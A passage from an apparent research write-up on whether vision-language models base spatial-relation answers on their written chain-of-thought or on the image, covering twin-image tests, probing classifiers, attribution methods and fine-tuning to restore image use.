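| Overlapping shapes, range | 3.0 to 76.5 | 2.0 to 8.9 |
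| Mirrored photographs, average | 69.6 | 3.4 |
| Photographed objects pasted over each other, average | 20.5 | 3.0 |

The change is most informative for models that used the image when answering directly. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the effect on overlapping shapes falls from 62.3 points to 8.4. In the mirrored photographs, 125 of the written relations were false, and the model didn't use the image to correct any of them.

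The meaning of the text matters more than its length. Neutral filler of the same length as the reasoning, placed in a separate turn, changed the accuracy of eight open models by at most 2.3 points. When Zhang replaced the first written claim with the true relation, five of six models scored 14 to 35 points higher than when they answered directly. This is strong evidence that the written relation helps determine the answer.

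Zhang notes that it is sensible for a model to follow its own reasoning if the reasoning is right. The twin test also forces a conflict that wouldn't arise in normal use. The size of the effect depends, too, on how much of the conclusion remains in the text. For the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, the image effect with fixed reasoning rose from 0.1 to 24.2 points when Zhang removed concluding phrases more strictly, still far below the 92.8 points for direct answers.

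These results also matter for evaluating attributions. Yuan and colleagues score how likely each word of a response is, given the input and the earlier words. Once the response has stated a spatial relation, the image may have little effect on the words that follow, so their test may mostly measure the image's effect on the words that first state the relation.

A model may also follow different rules depending on whether it writes out its reasoning before answering. When they answered directly, four of the seven models chose the lower shape as the closer one 85% to 96% of the time, on images where height was unrelated to depth. Writing out reasoning first made all 13 open models in this test rely less on height. An explanation of a model's direct answer may therefore be wrong about its chain-of-thought answer, even if the two answers match.

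The answer follows the text, but that doesn't explain how the model came to write the text. Zhang examined 3,014 cases where a model was right when it answered directly and wrong after reasoning. In 57%, the last relation it wrote was false. In 24%, the relation was true but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it, and in the rest it stated no relation. Yet in the three smaller models Zhang examined, a simple classifier could read the true depth order from the network's internal activity as the model wrote, with a balanced accuracy of 88% to 93%. Pushing the activity in the direction the classifier found did not improve accuracy overall. The classifier shows that the information was present, but not whether or how the model used it.

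The closed models Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon behaved differently, following the new image when it contradicted the relation they had written. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 followed the text, but Zhang had switched off their reasoning mode, so the difference may come from the setting rather than the model. In one example, Claude Opus 5.5 generated 196 hidden reasoning tokens before it overrode the visible text. For such a model, the visible explanation leaves out part of the process that produced the answer.

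Zhang also fine-tuned one open model on examples where the written reasoning stayed fixed and only the image determined the right answer. Afterwards, the model used the image again on natural photographs. The versions before and after this training could serve as a pair like the one in GridVQA-X. Researchers could give both versions the same image, question and written relation, swap images to confirm that only one version uses the image, and then run an explainer such as AttnLRP or VTRACE on each. Credit should shift from the written relation before training to the image after it. This would test whether the explainer finds the input that decides the answer in a large model, but not whether it finds the rule the model applies to the image.
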